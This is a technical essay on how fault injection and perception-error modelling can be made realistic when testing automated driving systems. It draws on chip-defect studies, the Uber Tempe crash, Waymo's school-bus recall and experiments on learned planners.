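At Google, the median faulty processor produced one wrong output per 1,220 hours of checking. If one chip in a thousand is faulty at that rate, the fleet averages one error per 1.2 million chip hours. Over 5,000 hours of driving, 0.1% of cars would have about four errors each and the rest would have none. A tester who assumed that errors strike all chips equally would expect the same total, but with one error in each of 0.4% of cars, and so would inject only a single error. A car with a faulty chip is in far more danger than the tester would estimate from the average, and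 recomputing a doubtful result on the same chip may give the same wrong answer.

Wang and colleagues examined 27 faulty processors closely. About half had a single defective core, and in the rest every core was defective. Just over half of the combinations of processor and test that produced errors did so more than once a minute. Within a combination, the errors tended to hit the same bit positions each time. Most of these recurring patterns involved one flipped bit, so a single-bit flip describes faults in ordinary processors better than it describes those in the simulated GPU. The assumptions that all bit positions are equally likely to flip and that each flip is independent fail for both.

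On six of the 27 processors, the error rate grew exponentially with core temperature. One processor made errors in a particular test only above 59 °C, well within its normal range, and days of testing at lower temperatures found none. Another core failed only when its neighbours were busy, because they shared its cooling. Dixit, Boyle and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting silent data corruptions in the wild*, also list temperature and age among the factors that make silent errors more frequent.

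Faults may not be independent of the situation. At a crowded junction on a hot day, the car's computer may have more objects to process, and so run hotter, when a wrong result would be most dangerous. None of these studies measured that effect in a car.

Whether a defective chip produces an error can also depend on the data it is processing. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective GPUs that ByteDance had used to train large language models. When they repeated the same matrix calculation with different inputs, one GPU gave wrong answers for numbers of every size, while another failed only for numbers within certain ranges. When they reran the work that had exposed a defect, the error recurred every time on some GPUs and as rarely as once in 100 million attempts on others. The defective GPUs' error-correction counts, clock speeds and temperatures looked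 the same as those of healthy GPUs.

A permanent hardware defect can cause symptoms that look random. ByteDance's engineers started ten training runs from the same saved state. In six of them the training error jumped suddenly, at a different point in each run, and in the other four it did not. The engineers traced the jumps to a defective GPU.

Such chips are hard to find before they enter service. Zheng and colleagues report that standard synthetic tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. Only a quarter of their cases emerged before deployment, and 40% emerged around a year afterwards. Alibaba, however, found 90% of its faulty processors before deployment. The difference may be due to the chips, the workloads or the thoroughness of the early tests, but we can't tell which from the published figures.

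Data centre operators can keep testing chips for defects after installing them. Meta (2025) runs dedicated tests on its whole fleet every 45 to 60 days, and shorter tests alongside normal work that cover the fleet within days. But a defect may be hard to reproduce even in a chip confirmed as suspect. When Google sent selected chips back to their makers for analysis, the makers could not reproduce the fault in 36% of cases. This makes it hard to build a realistic fault model from returned parts.

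A random single bit flip is the wrong model for a permanent fault. A tester could imitate one more closely by choosing a defect at the start, keeping it for the whole drive, and letting only certain instructions, values or temperatures trigger it. The tester would run many drives with each defect and weight the results by the share of chips that have it. Data centres provide a first estimate of that share, but car makers would need their own figures because their chips face different tests, temperatures and workloads.

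### A few bits matter most in a neural network

Neural networks consist largely of stored numbers called weights, and the effect of flipping a bit in a weight depends heavily on which bit it is. A standard 32-bit number has one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the scale, and 23 for the fraction, which sets the precise value. If a weight is 0.5, flipping the last bit of the fraction changes it by 0.00000006, and the network's output will almost certainly stay the same. The top bit of the exponent is the only one whose flip could swamp every other number in the calculation, because it turns the weight into 1.7 × 10³⁸.

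*Not All Faults Are Equal* (2026) reports the same pattern from 100,000 transient faults injected into a simulated open-source processor while it multiplied matrices. Silent errors were much more severe when they corrupted exponent bits. Silent errors were also at least ten times rarer with 8-bit numbers than with the longer formats.

Real defects seem to affect the most dangerous bits of floating-point numbers less often than the others. Tung and colleagues found that exponent bits flipped least often, and Wang and colleagues found that most errors were in the fraction. Among the wrong 64-bit floating-point results at Alibaba, 99.9% were off by less than 0.02%. Tests that flip every bit with equal probability therefore overstate the danger for these numbers. But integers have no exponent, and 40% of the wrong 32-bit integers were off by more than 100%. Driving software uses integers for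 data such as object labels and list positions, where even a small error can refer to the wrong object.

The effect of a fault also depends on where in the network it occurs. Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2025), in *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, injected hardware faults into YoloP, a network that finds lanes in camera images, and connected it to simulated lane-keeping systems. They tested straight roads, winding roads and roads with an obstacle, each in daylight, at night and in rain. The vulnerable layers were mostly in the early part of the network, which extracts features from the image, and in the part that produces the output. Most of the layers in between were much less sensitive. The type of road also changed how far a fault pushed the car sideways.

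Hegde and colleagues searched for the sensitive layers, then simulated driving with faults in only those layers. This method took about 1/43 of the computing needed to try every fault, and was better than random sampling at finding the most critical faults. Like DriveFI, the method finds dangerous faults but doesn't estimate how often they occur.

Suppose a network has 10 million weights, or 320 million bits, and flipping any one of 100 particular bits makes the car leave its lane. A random flip then has a 1 in 3.2 million chance of being dangerous, and 3,000 random injections would almost certainly find no dangerous flips. If radiation is the only cause of flips, it is correct to conclude that a flip is very unlikely to be dangerous. But if a defective memory cell holds one of the 100 bits, the car is in danger every time it uses the network, and the average over all bits doesn't measure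 that risk. Even a flip caused by radiation can last, because the software may load the weights once at the start of a drive and only read them after that.

Large language models show the same contrast between minor and serious errors. Zheng and colleagues changed a random 10% of the values in a model by 1% or 10% during training. The training error initially differed from normal by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued. Yet the defective GPUs in their cluster caused large jumps in the training error, and some crashed the software by corrupting an integer used to look up data. These experiments show that a model can tolerate millions of small random errors and still fail because of a few particular ones. They are only indirect evidence about driving, because they concern training and a car runs a finished network.

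### Injected bugs and the bugs that escape testing

Software bugs fit the random model less well than any hardware defect does. Testers usually inject a bug by making a small change to the code, such as deleting a check or replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Many of these changes have no effect in a given test, because the altered line never runs or running it doesn't change the result.

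Injected bugs that do have an effect may be too obvious. Developers test their software before release, so the bugs that reach the road are the ones their tests missed. In *On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection*, Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues (2013) ran more than 3.8 million experiments on three real systems to see whether injected bugs would also escape testing. Up to 72% were unrepresentative because the systems' existing tests consistently caught them. The proportion varied between parts of the code, and the researchers proposed filtering out these bugs automatically.

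Without a filter, the easy bugs can dominate the result. Suppose that 72% of the injected bugs are easy to catch and that 80% of these crash the software, while only 20% of the harder ones do. The tester would see crashes in 63% of runs and might conclude that most bugs are obvious enough for a backup to take over in time. But the bugs that reach the road are the harder ones, and 80% of those would not cause a crash. Studies of failures in service confirm that real bugs can also leave software running with wrong data.

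Records of bugs in driving software give a better idea of which faults to inject. *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs* (Garcia, Feng and colleagues, 2020) classifies 499 bugs that developers had fixed in Apollo and Autoware. The most common causes were wrongly implemented algorithms and wrong configuration settings. A one-line change can imitate a wrong setting quite well, but it poorly imitates an algorithm that handles most junctions correctly and misjudges who has priority at an unusual one.

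These records are biased too, since they contain only bugs that somebody noticed and fixed. They also don't give a rate per hour of driving.

Injecting software faults is still useful for checking whether the rest of the car can handle a wrong output. It can't show how often wrong outputs will occur, because developers can usually fix a bug once they know what triggers it, and nobody knows what triggers the bugs that remain.

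## Why perception errors do not behave like random faults

A trained detector fails more like a buggy program than like a chip hit by radiation. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it gives essentially the same output whenever it receives the same image. If it misses a cyclist in front of a hedge, it will miss the cyclist every time it receives that image. The randomness comes from which scenes the car encounters, as Butler and Finelli argued about the inputs to ordinary software.

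A detector typically gives each possible object a confidence score and reports those that score above a threshold. If a pedestrian's score is close to the threshold, slight movements can push it above or below, so she flickers in and out of the object list. If her score is far below the threshold, she stays missing until the scene changes enough to raise it, which usually takes longer than one frame. At 7.5 frames a second, a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second moves only 19 centimetres between frames, while her coat stays the same colour and the light hardly changes.

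*A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) distinguishes three kinds of perception error: errors about whether an object exists, such as missing one; errors about its state, such as its speed; and errors about its class, such as mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist. All three can depend on the scene. *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Piazzoni, Slavik and colleagues, 2020) notes that distant objects cover fewer camera pixels and return fewer LiDAR points, dark surfaces can degrade LiDAR detection, and low sun can blind a sensor.

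Some of these conditions also make driving more dangerous. Popov, Buerkle and colleagues (2022) acknowledge in *Modelling road hazards and the effect on AV safety of hazardous failures* that hazardous surroundings may be especially hard to perceive. A tester has to choose realistic moments for the misses and also decide how long each one should last.

### Ten misses in a row

Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames, and the car will hit her if the detector misses her in ten particular frames in a row. If the misses are independent, the probability is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. If each miss is followed by another with probability 0.9, it is

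0.01 × 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.004

or about one in 260.

Both detectors have a 1% miss rate for pedestrians. At 7.5 frames a second with a pedestrian in view, the persistent detector would start a run of ten misses about every six minutes, while the independent one would take about 420 billion years to produce such a run.

The persistent detector works for 990 frames on average, then misses ten, so deleting an obstacle for a single frame would not imitate it.

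The 0.9 is only an illustration, but Popov and colleagues measured how long real misses last. They trained and tested PointPillars, a neural network that finds objects in LiDAR data, on separate parts of a set of driving recordings released by Lyft. The average miss lasted between a few frames and about 50. They convert frames to time at 25 frames a second, so 50 frames is two seconds, in which a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 56 metres.

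Popov and colleagues nevertheless concluded that how long a miss lasts hardly affects safety. They built a statistical model of motorway driving in which the car sometimes overlooks a hazard, and calculated the probability of an accident within 9,100 hours. Varying the average length of a miss between 0.8 and 3.2 seconds made no visible difference to that probability, but it rose from almost 2% to 8% when they increased the chance of overlooking a hazard from one in 10,000 to five in 10,000.

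However, their model gives each overlooked hazard a fixed chance of ending in an accident, no matter how long the car overlooks it. A longer miss could hardly make an accident more likely in the model, so the result doesn't show that duration is unimportant on the road.

In a driving simulation, Piazzoni and colleagues had Apollo follow another vehicle to a red traffic light while a simulated detector intermittently lost that vehicle. They varied the share of time the detector detected the vehicle and the average length of each gap in detection. Gap length affected collisions much more than the detection rate did. Raising the detection rate reduced collisions only until the rate reached about 75%, and Apollo could avoid a collision even at low detection rates if the gaps were short enough.

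### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board used the car's data to reconstruct the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

The radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, and the LiDAR detected her 0.4 seconds later. The car was travelling at about 20 metres per second, so it was about 110 metres away when the radar detected her. Braking at 7 metres per second squared would have stopped it in less than 30 metres.

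The software classified the pedestrian as a vehicle, then as an unknown object, then as a vehicle again, and later as a bicycle. Each time the class changed, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. Without that record, it could not detect that she was walking steadily into the car's path, and it often predicted that she would stay where she was.

The software detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then waited one second before braking, a delay Uber had built in to prevent hard braking for false alarms. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before the impact and hit the woman at 39 miles an hour. The safety driver had been looking away from the road.

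The sensors had detected Herzberg in time, so a test that deletes pedestrians from the object list would not have reproduced this crash. Each classification lasted only a second or so, and the changes might have looked like random flicker in a log. But they had a common cause, which was present for as long as she was on the road. Uber had not designed the software to expect pedestrians to cross outside marked crossings.

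Piazzoni and colleagues reproduced the failure in simulation. Their detector located a jaywalking pedestrian perfectly in every frame but sometimes treated her as a new object. As the probability of this error approached one half, the Apollo driving software could no longer estimate her speed and did not brake for her. When Apollo was following another vehicle, it handled frequent, brief losses of detection better than rare, long ones. Apollo needs a speed estimate to predict whether a pedestrian at the roadside will cross its path, but a vehicle straight ahead is already in its path. Testers therefore need to know what kind of error occurs in each situation and how long it lasts.

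### Where to inject a perception error

Testers can corrupt the sensor data and let the car's own perception software make the mistakes, so they don't have to guess which objects will disappear or for how long. But the corruption has to last as long as it would in real driving. A raindrop on the lens stays in the same place for many frames, whereas fresh random noise gives the detector a new chance to find the object in every frame.

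This method requires the complete perception software and recorded or simulated sensor data. Simulating a camera takes a lot of computing because the simulator must produce every image at full resolution and speed. The images may still differ from real ones in ways that affect a neural network. Hoss and colleagues consider tests on real roads essential because sensors interact with their surroundings in ways that are hard to simulate. They also report that nobody can write a complete specification for a perception system, except by defining its training data. Any list of corruptions to test will therefore be incomplete.

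Altering the object list avoids this work, but the tester must then choose when each error starts, how long it lasts and which errors occur together. Those choices are guesses unless the tester bases them on records of real errors.

A perception error model receives the true positions of surrounding objects from the simulator and returns what a real perception system might have reported. Fitting one requires recordings of the real system's output alongside a reliable record of what was actually there. *PEM* (Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues, 2023) cites an argument that a simulation needn't look realistic if the errors reaching the planner have the same distribution as real ones. The argument is sound, but the difficulty is then getting that distribution right.

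### Fitting a model to recorded errors

Piazzoni and colleagues fitted their model to nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 recordings from Boston and Singapore, each 20 seconds long. Its labels give the true positions of objects twice a second. The researchers replayed the recordings through Apollo's perception software and compared its output with the labels.

One model of perception errors divides the area around the car into cells 30 degrees wide and 10 metres deep, and sorts objects by how much of each is visible. For each combination of cell and visibility, it estimates how often a detected object is missed at the next step, and how often a missed one is detected again. It also fits a bell curve to the position errors of detected objects. This is a form of hidden Markov model, in which a system moves between states (here, detected and missed) and each state produces its own pattern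 of measurements. Because the chance of a miss depends on whether the object was missed at the last step, the model reproduces the way misses persist over time.

They then tested how Apollo would drive with each of three perception systems. In 500 simulated encounters with a jaywalking pedestrian, the camera-only version came within one metre of her in 99.2%. The LiDAR-only version and the version with camera, LiDAR and radar never did, although 500 runs can't rule out a rate of up to 0.6%. The camera-only system placed the pedestrian so inaccurately that Apollo didn't predict the collision. It detected her about as often as the other systems did, so comparing detection rates alone would not have revealed the problem.

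The model includes missed and misplaced objects but not false detections, because it calculates errors only for objects that exist. It therefore can't simulate a car braking for a pedestrian who isn't there. It also treats misses as independent across objects. A detector may well miss two pedestrians together when they stand in the same glare, but in the model this happens only as often as it would by chance, given the probability of missing each one.

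A model with only two states can also underestimate long misses. Each cell still mixes easy and hard objects because the cells are not divided by weather, clothing or colour. Suppose a detector misses 1% of frames in one cell. Half of the missed frames show people in bright clothes, whose misses continue to the next frame with a probability of 0.82, and half show people in dark clothes, for whom the probability is 0.98. The average is 0.9. Using only that average, the chance of 50 misses in a row from a given frame is one in 17,500. The true chance is one in 540, because nearly all long misses involve people in dark clothes.

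The average length of a miss also depends on the time between steps. If a miss continues with a probability of 0.9 from one half-second to the next, it lasts five seconds on average. A tester who applied the same 0.9 to every frame of a simulation running at 7.5 frames a second would shorten the average to 1.3 seconds.

Piazzoni and colleagues describe two other models, with a longer memory, that reproduce how errors in an object's position and size develop over time. One is a hidden Markov model that also takes earlier errors into account. The other is a generative adversarial network, which trains one neural network to produce sequences of errors and a second to tell them from real ones. When the second network can no longer tell them apart, the sequences should be realistic. However, both models can reproduce only patterns that occur in the recordings. Without a recording of a pedestrian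 pushing a bicycle across a dark road, for example, they have no data on how the software would classify her.

A perception error model is valid if the car behaves with it as it would with its real perception system. Piazzoni and colleagues note that properly checking a model fitted to real data would require physical tests. Checking that the model's errors match the recorded ones in size and distribution is easier but provides weaker evidence, because the distribution can match on average and still lack the rare long misses that cause crashes.

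### Six kinds of error at one junction

Nascimento and colleagues simulated a junction where a car had to cross a one-way street through gaps between five vehicles that had right of way. The 8,695 baseline runs included ordinary sensor noise. In the other 9,661 runs, the researchers also enabled one of six kinds of error, which they called hallucinations.

Enabling the errors roughly tripled the odds of a collision (runs with a collision divided by runs without). The published statistics imply that collisions rose from about 1.3% of runs to 3.9%. The table estimates the share of runs with a collision for each kind of error in the same way. In the baseline, the car's minimum distance from the nearest crossing vehicle averaged 8.62 metres.

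| Injected error | Odds of a collision relative to baseline | Estimated share of runs with a collision | Reduction in average minimum distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed vehicle | 5.20 | 6.3% | 1.42 m |
| Blind region | 4.92 | 6.0% | 1.85 m |
| Rotated camera view | 2.52 | 3.2% | 1.72 m |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 | 2.8% | 1.60 m |
| Delayed perception | 1.81 | 2.3% | 1.11 m |
| Wrong distance to the junction | 1.46 (could be chance) | 1.9% | 1.52 m |

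The experiment also directly tests the effect of persistence. The researchers redrew intermittent errors in every simulation cycle, about 69 times a second, but permanent ones only once per run. At a setting of 10%, an intermittent error is therefore active for a tenth of every run, and a permanent error is active throughout a tenth of the runs. The total time with an error is about the same, but permanent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 3.86 and intermittent ones by 2.34. Permanent errors added about twice as many runs with a collision as intermittent ones did.

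The averages understate how dangerous a permanent error was when it occurred, because most runs in the permanent group had no error. The settings ranged from 1% to 50%, and only about 18% of the runs contained an error. If the other runs had collisions at the baseline rate, about one in five runs with an active permanent error ended in a collision.

Real misses often last longer than the experiment's intermittent errors but not as long as its permanent ones. Even at the 50% setting, an intermittent error lasted only two cycles on average, or 0.03 seconds, much shorter than a camera frame in the tests of Jha and colleagues. A permanent error lasted for the whole approach. The experiment did not include misses lasting one or two seconds, like the longer ones that Popov and colleagues measured.

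The distance results are hard to believe. At the 1% setting, about half the runs contained no injected error, yet the average minimum distance fell by 1.62 metres, nearly as much as the 1.77 metres at 50%. For permanent errors, the reported reduction was 1.73 metres, but more than four-fifths of the runs had no active error, so the average could have fallen by at most about 1.6 metres even if every active error had reduced the distance to zero. Either the injected and baseline runs differed in some other way, or the published figures contain a mistake.

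The collision results are more credible because they fit what we would expect if the errors caused the collisions. Collisions did not rise significantly at the 1% or 5% setting, but at 50% their odds were 8.53 times the baseline. However, if another difference between the two groups explains the distances, it could have affected collisions too. Nascimento and colleagues recommend that future studies report how many errors were actually active, which would help determine whether the errors were responsible.

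Even if every figure is right, the experiment measures how sensitive one car is to errors at one junction, not how often it would crash on the road. The researchers chose error probabilities to cover a wide range, and the errors occurred regardless of light, distance or traffic.

The ranking of errors could therefore differ in service. Enabling missed vehicles added about five collisions per 100 runs, and enabling phantoms added 1.5. If a real perception system produced phantoms ten times as often as misses, phantoms would cause three times as many collisions.

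The junction's layout also affected the results. Rotating the camera view 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision about sevenfold, but no rotation to the left had a significant effect. Hiding or inventing the first crossing vehicle raised the odds sixfold, while doing the same to the third reduced them to about a quarter of the baseline. Delaying perception by 0.29 seconds had no significant effect, but a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds. Nascimento and colleagues attribute several of these patterns to the traffic and road layout, and warn that the effect sizes apply only to the scenario they tested.

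### Do synthetic corruptions predict real ones?

Testers who corrupt sensor data usually add artificial fog, snow or blur to clear pictures. Whether this predicts performance in real bad weather is disputed. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori et al., 2020) compared 204 image classifiers and found that robustness to synthetic corruptions often brought little or no robustness to natural changes in the images.

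Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion for driving scenes. They tested neural networks, all trained on the same set of street scenes, that label every pixel as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They measured the networks' performance on similar pictures with 15 kinds of artificial corruption, then on real pictures taken at night and in rain, snow and fog. Average performance on the two sets had a correlation of 0.759, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

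The agreement varied widely between conditions:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

A correlation of 0.349 means that performance in synthetic fog accounts for only about 12% of the variation in performance in real fog. Synthetic frost, made by laying a semi-transparent picture of frost over the image, predicted performance in real fog better than synthetic fog did. Synthetic snow gave the best match, even though it looks different from real snow to people. How realistic a corruption looks is therefore a poor test of whether it will predict a network's mistakes.

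The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Taori and colleagues adjusted for each classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures, because a better classifier tends to do better on everything. Agnihotri and colleagues compared unadjusted scores, so some of their correlation may reflect that some networks are better overall. An engineer choosing between two networks can still use the unadjusted scores, because the reason one network does better doesn't affect the choice. But those scores are weak evidence that training a network to cope with artificial fog will help it in real fog.

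It is also unclear how far the result extends beyond labelling pixels. *DispBench* (2025), a benchmark for software that estimates depth from a pair of images, relies on the same correlation and calls it safe to assume that the match holds for another vision task. This assumption does not confirm the result, so there is still reason to repeat the comparison for each task.

Even a perfect correlation would not give the tester a failure rate. Suppose every detector misses five times as many pedestrians in real snow as in synthetic snow. The correlation would be 1 and the synthetic test would rank the detectors correctly, but it would understate every miss rate fivefold. The comparison by Agnihotri and colleagues also scores images one at a time, so it can't show how long a miss lasts. To measure that, a tester needs continuous recordings from real bad weather, with reliable labels for the objects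 the detector failed to see.

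## What changes when the planner is learned

A planner's output is harder to judge than a detector's. If a detector misses a pedestrian, the tester knows it was wrong because the pedestrian was there. *SafePlanner* (Kim, Han et al., 2026) gives the example of a vehicle stopped in the lane ahead. A car might wait, change lanes, or pull out briefly and return, and any of these can be right depending on the traffic.

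Engineers write a traditional planner as code, with rules such as how much room to leave a cyclist. A learned planner is a neural network trained on recordings of driving, usually to copy the human driver. An end-to-end network combines perception and planning, turning camera images directly into a path or a steering angle. Fault injection is difficult to apply to learned planners because they can fail when no part is broken, which leaves the test no fault to imitate, and because their mistakes change what the cameras see next. An end-to-end network may also have no object list to corrupt.

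### Bad decisions with nothing broken

Suppose a learned planner makes a car pull out too early at a junction, even though perception gave it the correct positions, the hardware was healthy, and the network calculated exactly what its weights produce for that input. A tester can overwrite the planner's output with a bad path to see whether the rest of the car can handle it, but this doesn't show when the planner will produce a bad path by itself.

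The alternative is to leave the car intact and vary the traffic. Kim and colleagues did this with Baidu's Apollo, whose planner is ordinary code in the version they tested. The planner selects one of 14 scenes at each moment, such as following a lane or turning at a traffic light, and runs a fixed sequence of steps for it. The researchers combined 30 possible changes of scene with 32 kinds of behaviour by one other vehicle, such as cutting in while braking. A genetic algorithm then varied that vehicle's position, speed and manoeuvre to search for worse outcomes.

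Of 20,635 tests, 520 ended in hazardous behaviour, which includes getting stuck and failing to reach the destination. At most 113 were collisions. Kim and colleagues traced the 520 failures to 15 causes, 14 previously unknown. In one kind of collision, Apollo hit a stopped vehicle that perception had detected reliably from about 20 metres away. Full braking would have stopped the car in 6.5 metres, but the planner's path calculation prioritised a comfortable ride. In another kind of failure, the car would not change lane because the lane centres were 3.88 metres apart and the code allowed at most 3.8.

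Kim and colleagues fixed four of the 15 causes with small patches and saw no side effects. A learned planner has no 3.8-metre limit to edit, so engineers would have to retrain it or add a rule around it. Retraining can change its behaviour in situations it used to handle well.

The researchers also used the planner's code to choose which situations to test and to check how thorough the tests were. Their tests ran 84% of the functions and 63% of the decisions in the measured parts of the planner. These percentages would mean little for a neural network, which typically performs the same calculations whatever the input, so one second of driving could reach full coverage. The traffic scenarios would still work because a tester can run them without looking inside the planner. In a nine-hour comparison, purely random scenarios found four distinct bugs and the full method found ten.

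### The school-bus recall

In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 driverless cars because the cars sometimes drove past stopped school buses. American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop arm while children get on or off, and other drivers must wait.

The road-safety regulator, NHTSA, had opened an investigation in October after a media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a Waymo car with no safety driver approached the right side of a stopped bus from a side street on 22 September. It stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to children getting off. It then continued down the road past the extended stop arm.

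NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's explanation. The software already had features to keep the car from holding up priority vehicles, including school buses. These features had not caused the problem until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car on.

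As far as the documents show, no component had failed. Waymo reports that the sensors remained fully functional, and the recall covers only software. But this is the company's own account. A week before the recall, NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asked whether any system had been in a degraded state in each incident, and the recall report addresses this only in general terms. The report also doesn't specify whether the new prediction method is a neural network. Even so, a poor choice made with working sensors is the kind of failure to expect from a learned planner.

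Injecting random sensor faults and bit flips would have been a poor way to find this problem, because it required only a fault-free car and a stopped bus. A tester could have found it by overwriting the planner's input with a prediction that the bus was about to leave. But the tester would have to think of that test, and a network that predicts and plans in one piece may have no separate prediction to overwrite. Running the new software past simulated school buses, without injecting faults, would have been simpler.

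Waymo knew of 12 police citations for this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, and no collisions. Its cars were driving about two million miles a week, so there was one citation per 1.2 million miles. Mileage is a poor measure of this failure because it can happen only when a car meets a school bus. If the cars met a stopped bus once every 5,000 miles, for example, one encounter in 240 would have led to a citation. NHTSA asked Waymo how many stopped school buses each car had encountered, which a tester would need to know to calculate the actual rate per encounter.

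By 17 November 2025, Waymo had updated every car so that waiting for the bus took priority. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents its investigation had identified happened after the update. That count alone doesn't show that the fix failed, because the faulty version was in wide use for about two months, while nearly a year had passed since the update. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

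At least one later incident began instead with a remote assistant's mistake. A preliminary account, NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past. Fault injection suits this case well because a tester can supply the wrong answer every time and check whether the car still waits, although only service records can show how often assistants make the mistake.

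Two further Waymo recalls involve poor decisions. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars that might slow down but not stop when they detect a flooded lane on a faster road. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) concerns cars that might drive at speed into motorway construction zones. In the second case, the software either gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the construction zone, so faulty perception may have been part of the cause.

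### How a small error grows

When a tester replays a recorded drive, a small steering error by the planner does not change the next frame. On the road it does, because the planner's output moves the car. Engineers call this a closed loop. Every driving system works in one, but a learned planner is at particular risk because people mostly drive near the middle of the lane. Its training recordings may contain too few examples of a car well off centre for the network to learn to steer back.

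Suppose a planner makes ten decisions a second. While the car is within 50 centimetres of the lane centre, each decision reduces its offset by 10%. Further out, where the planner has no training examples, each decision increases the offset by 10%. If e_t is the offset after t decisions,

e_(t+1) = 0.9 × e_t within 50 centimetres, and 1.1 × e_t beyond

A fault that pushes the car 40 centimetres off centre is harmless, and the offset shrinks to 5 centimetres after two seconds. But if a fault pushes the car 60 centimetres off centre, it is 1.9 metres off after 1.2 seconds, probably in the next lane. A tool that predicts only one frame ahead, as DriveFI does, would show only the initial increase from 60 to 66 centimetres.

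Faults that are harmless on their own can also be dangerous together. If two faults one decision apart each push the car 30 centimetres in the same direction, the offset reaches 57 centimetres and keeps growing. If the faults are a second apart, the offset peaks at about 40 centimetres and then shrinks. A tester who injects one fault per run would conclude that this planner is safe against 30-centimetre faults, which is true only if such faults rarely occur close together.

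The worst case for a whole drive is a planner that never recovers. Suppose it makes a mistake with probability ε at each step while the situation is familiar, and after its first mistake gets every later step wrong too. If mistakes didn't affect later inputs, a drive of T steps would contain εT mistakes on average. With no recovery, the average is

Σ_t (1 − (1 − ε)^t) ≈ ε × T² / 2

where t runs from 1 to T, and the approximation holds while εT is small. For one mistake in 10,000 steps and a drive of 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds, the averages are 0.1 and 48. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure and nearly quadruples the second.

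Real planners usually do better than this. If the planner takes 20 steps on average to get back on course, the 100 seconds contain about two wrong steps instead of 48. Recovery therefore matters as much as the rate of mistakes. A test on recorded images can't measure recovery, but fault injection can if the simulation responds to what the car does. The tester pushes the simulated car off course, or briefly corrupts the steering, and checks whether the planner brings it back.

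Hand-written planners can also fail in a closed loop. In one failure that Kim and colleagues found, Apollo tried to change lane before a stop sign, failed, and calculated a new route, which erased its planning history. By then the front of the car had crossed the stop line, so the code selected the ordinary lane-following scene. Apollo stops at a sign by placing a virtual wall in front of the car, and only the stop-sign scene can remove the wall, so the car stayed there permanently. A tester checking individual decisions could easily miss this deadlock, because it depends on their order.

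### Injecting faults without an object list

An end-to-end network takes in images and outputs a steering angle or a path. Its intermediate values may not include an entry such as "pedestrian, 30 metres ahead" that a tester could delete. The tester can still change those values, but without knowing what mistake the change represents. Some networks also produce an object list for engineers to inspect, but deleting an entry has no effect on the driving if the planner doesn't use that list.

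A tester could imitate a missed pedestrian by erasing the pedestrian from every frame of every camera that shows them. The network then responds to an empty road. It might respond differently to a pedestrian it fails to recognise, for example by slowing down for a dark shape, so the test could make the car look worse than it is. Corrupting the images is more realistic when the fault is in the camera itself, such as a lost frame or a cracked lens.

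Overwriting the steering angle or path tests the safety checker, if there is one, and the network's ability to recover.

Testers can also damage the weights. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026) describes such a test on language models that carry out tasks with software tools. For each damaged run, the researchers flip two bits in one randomly chosen weight and leave it damaged until the task ends. They did 6,814 runs across 218 tasks, including 8 to 13 undamaged runs of each task. The undamaged runs are needed for comparison because a language model may succeed at a task once and fail the next time even without damage. The same approach would work on a driving network, although random choice can easily miss the few bits that matter most.

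### Dropped frames and bit flips on a car computer

*FaultGene* reports experiments on both kinds of design. A simulator on a workstation sends camera images to a small computer of the sort used in vehicles, which runs the driving software and sends back commands. Engineers call this hardware-in-the-loop testing. Because the loop is closed, an error in one frame can affect the next.

One of the two systems has separate modules for perception, planning and control, and its planner is a small neural network trained on driving data. The other is PilotNet, an end-to-end network that turns front-camera images into steering commands. The researchers dropped a share of the camera frames and recorded how often each system completed its manoeuvre.

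| System and manoeuvre | 1% dropped | 2% dropped | 5% dropped | 10% dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, following a vehicle | 99.58% | 99.58% | 97.92% | 94.16% |
| Modular, sharp turn | 100.00% | 99.58% | 96.25% | 88.75% |
| Modular, overtaking | 97.08% | 87.50% | 73.75% | 54.58% |
| PilotNet, following a lane | 100.00% | 100.00% | 94.16% | 90.33% |
| PilotNet, sharp turn | 98.39% | 98.39% | 92.58% | 84.60% |

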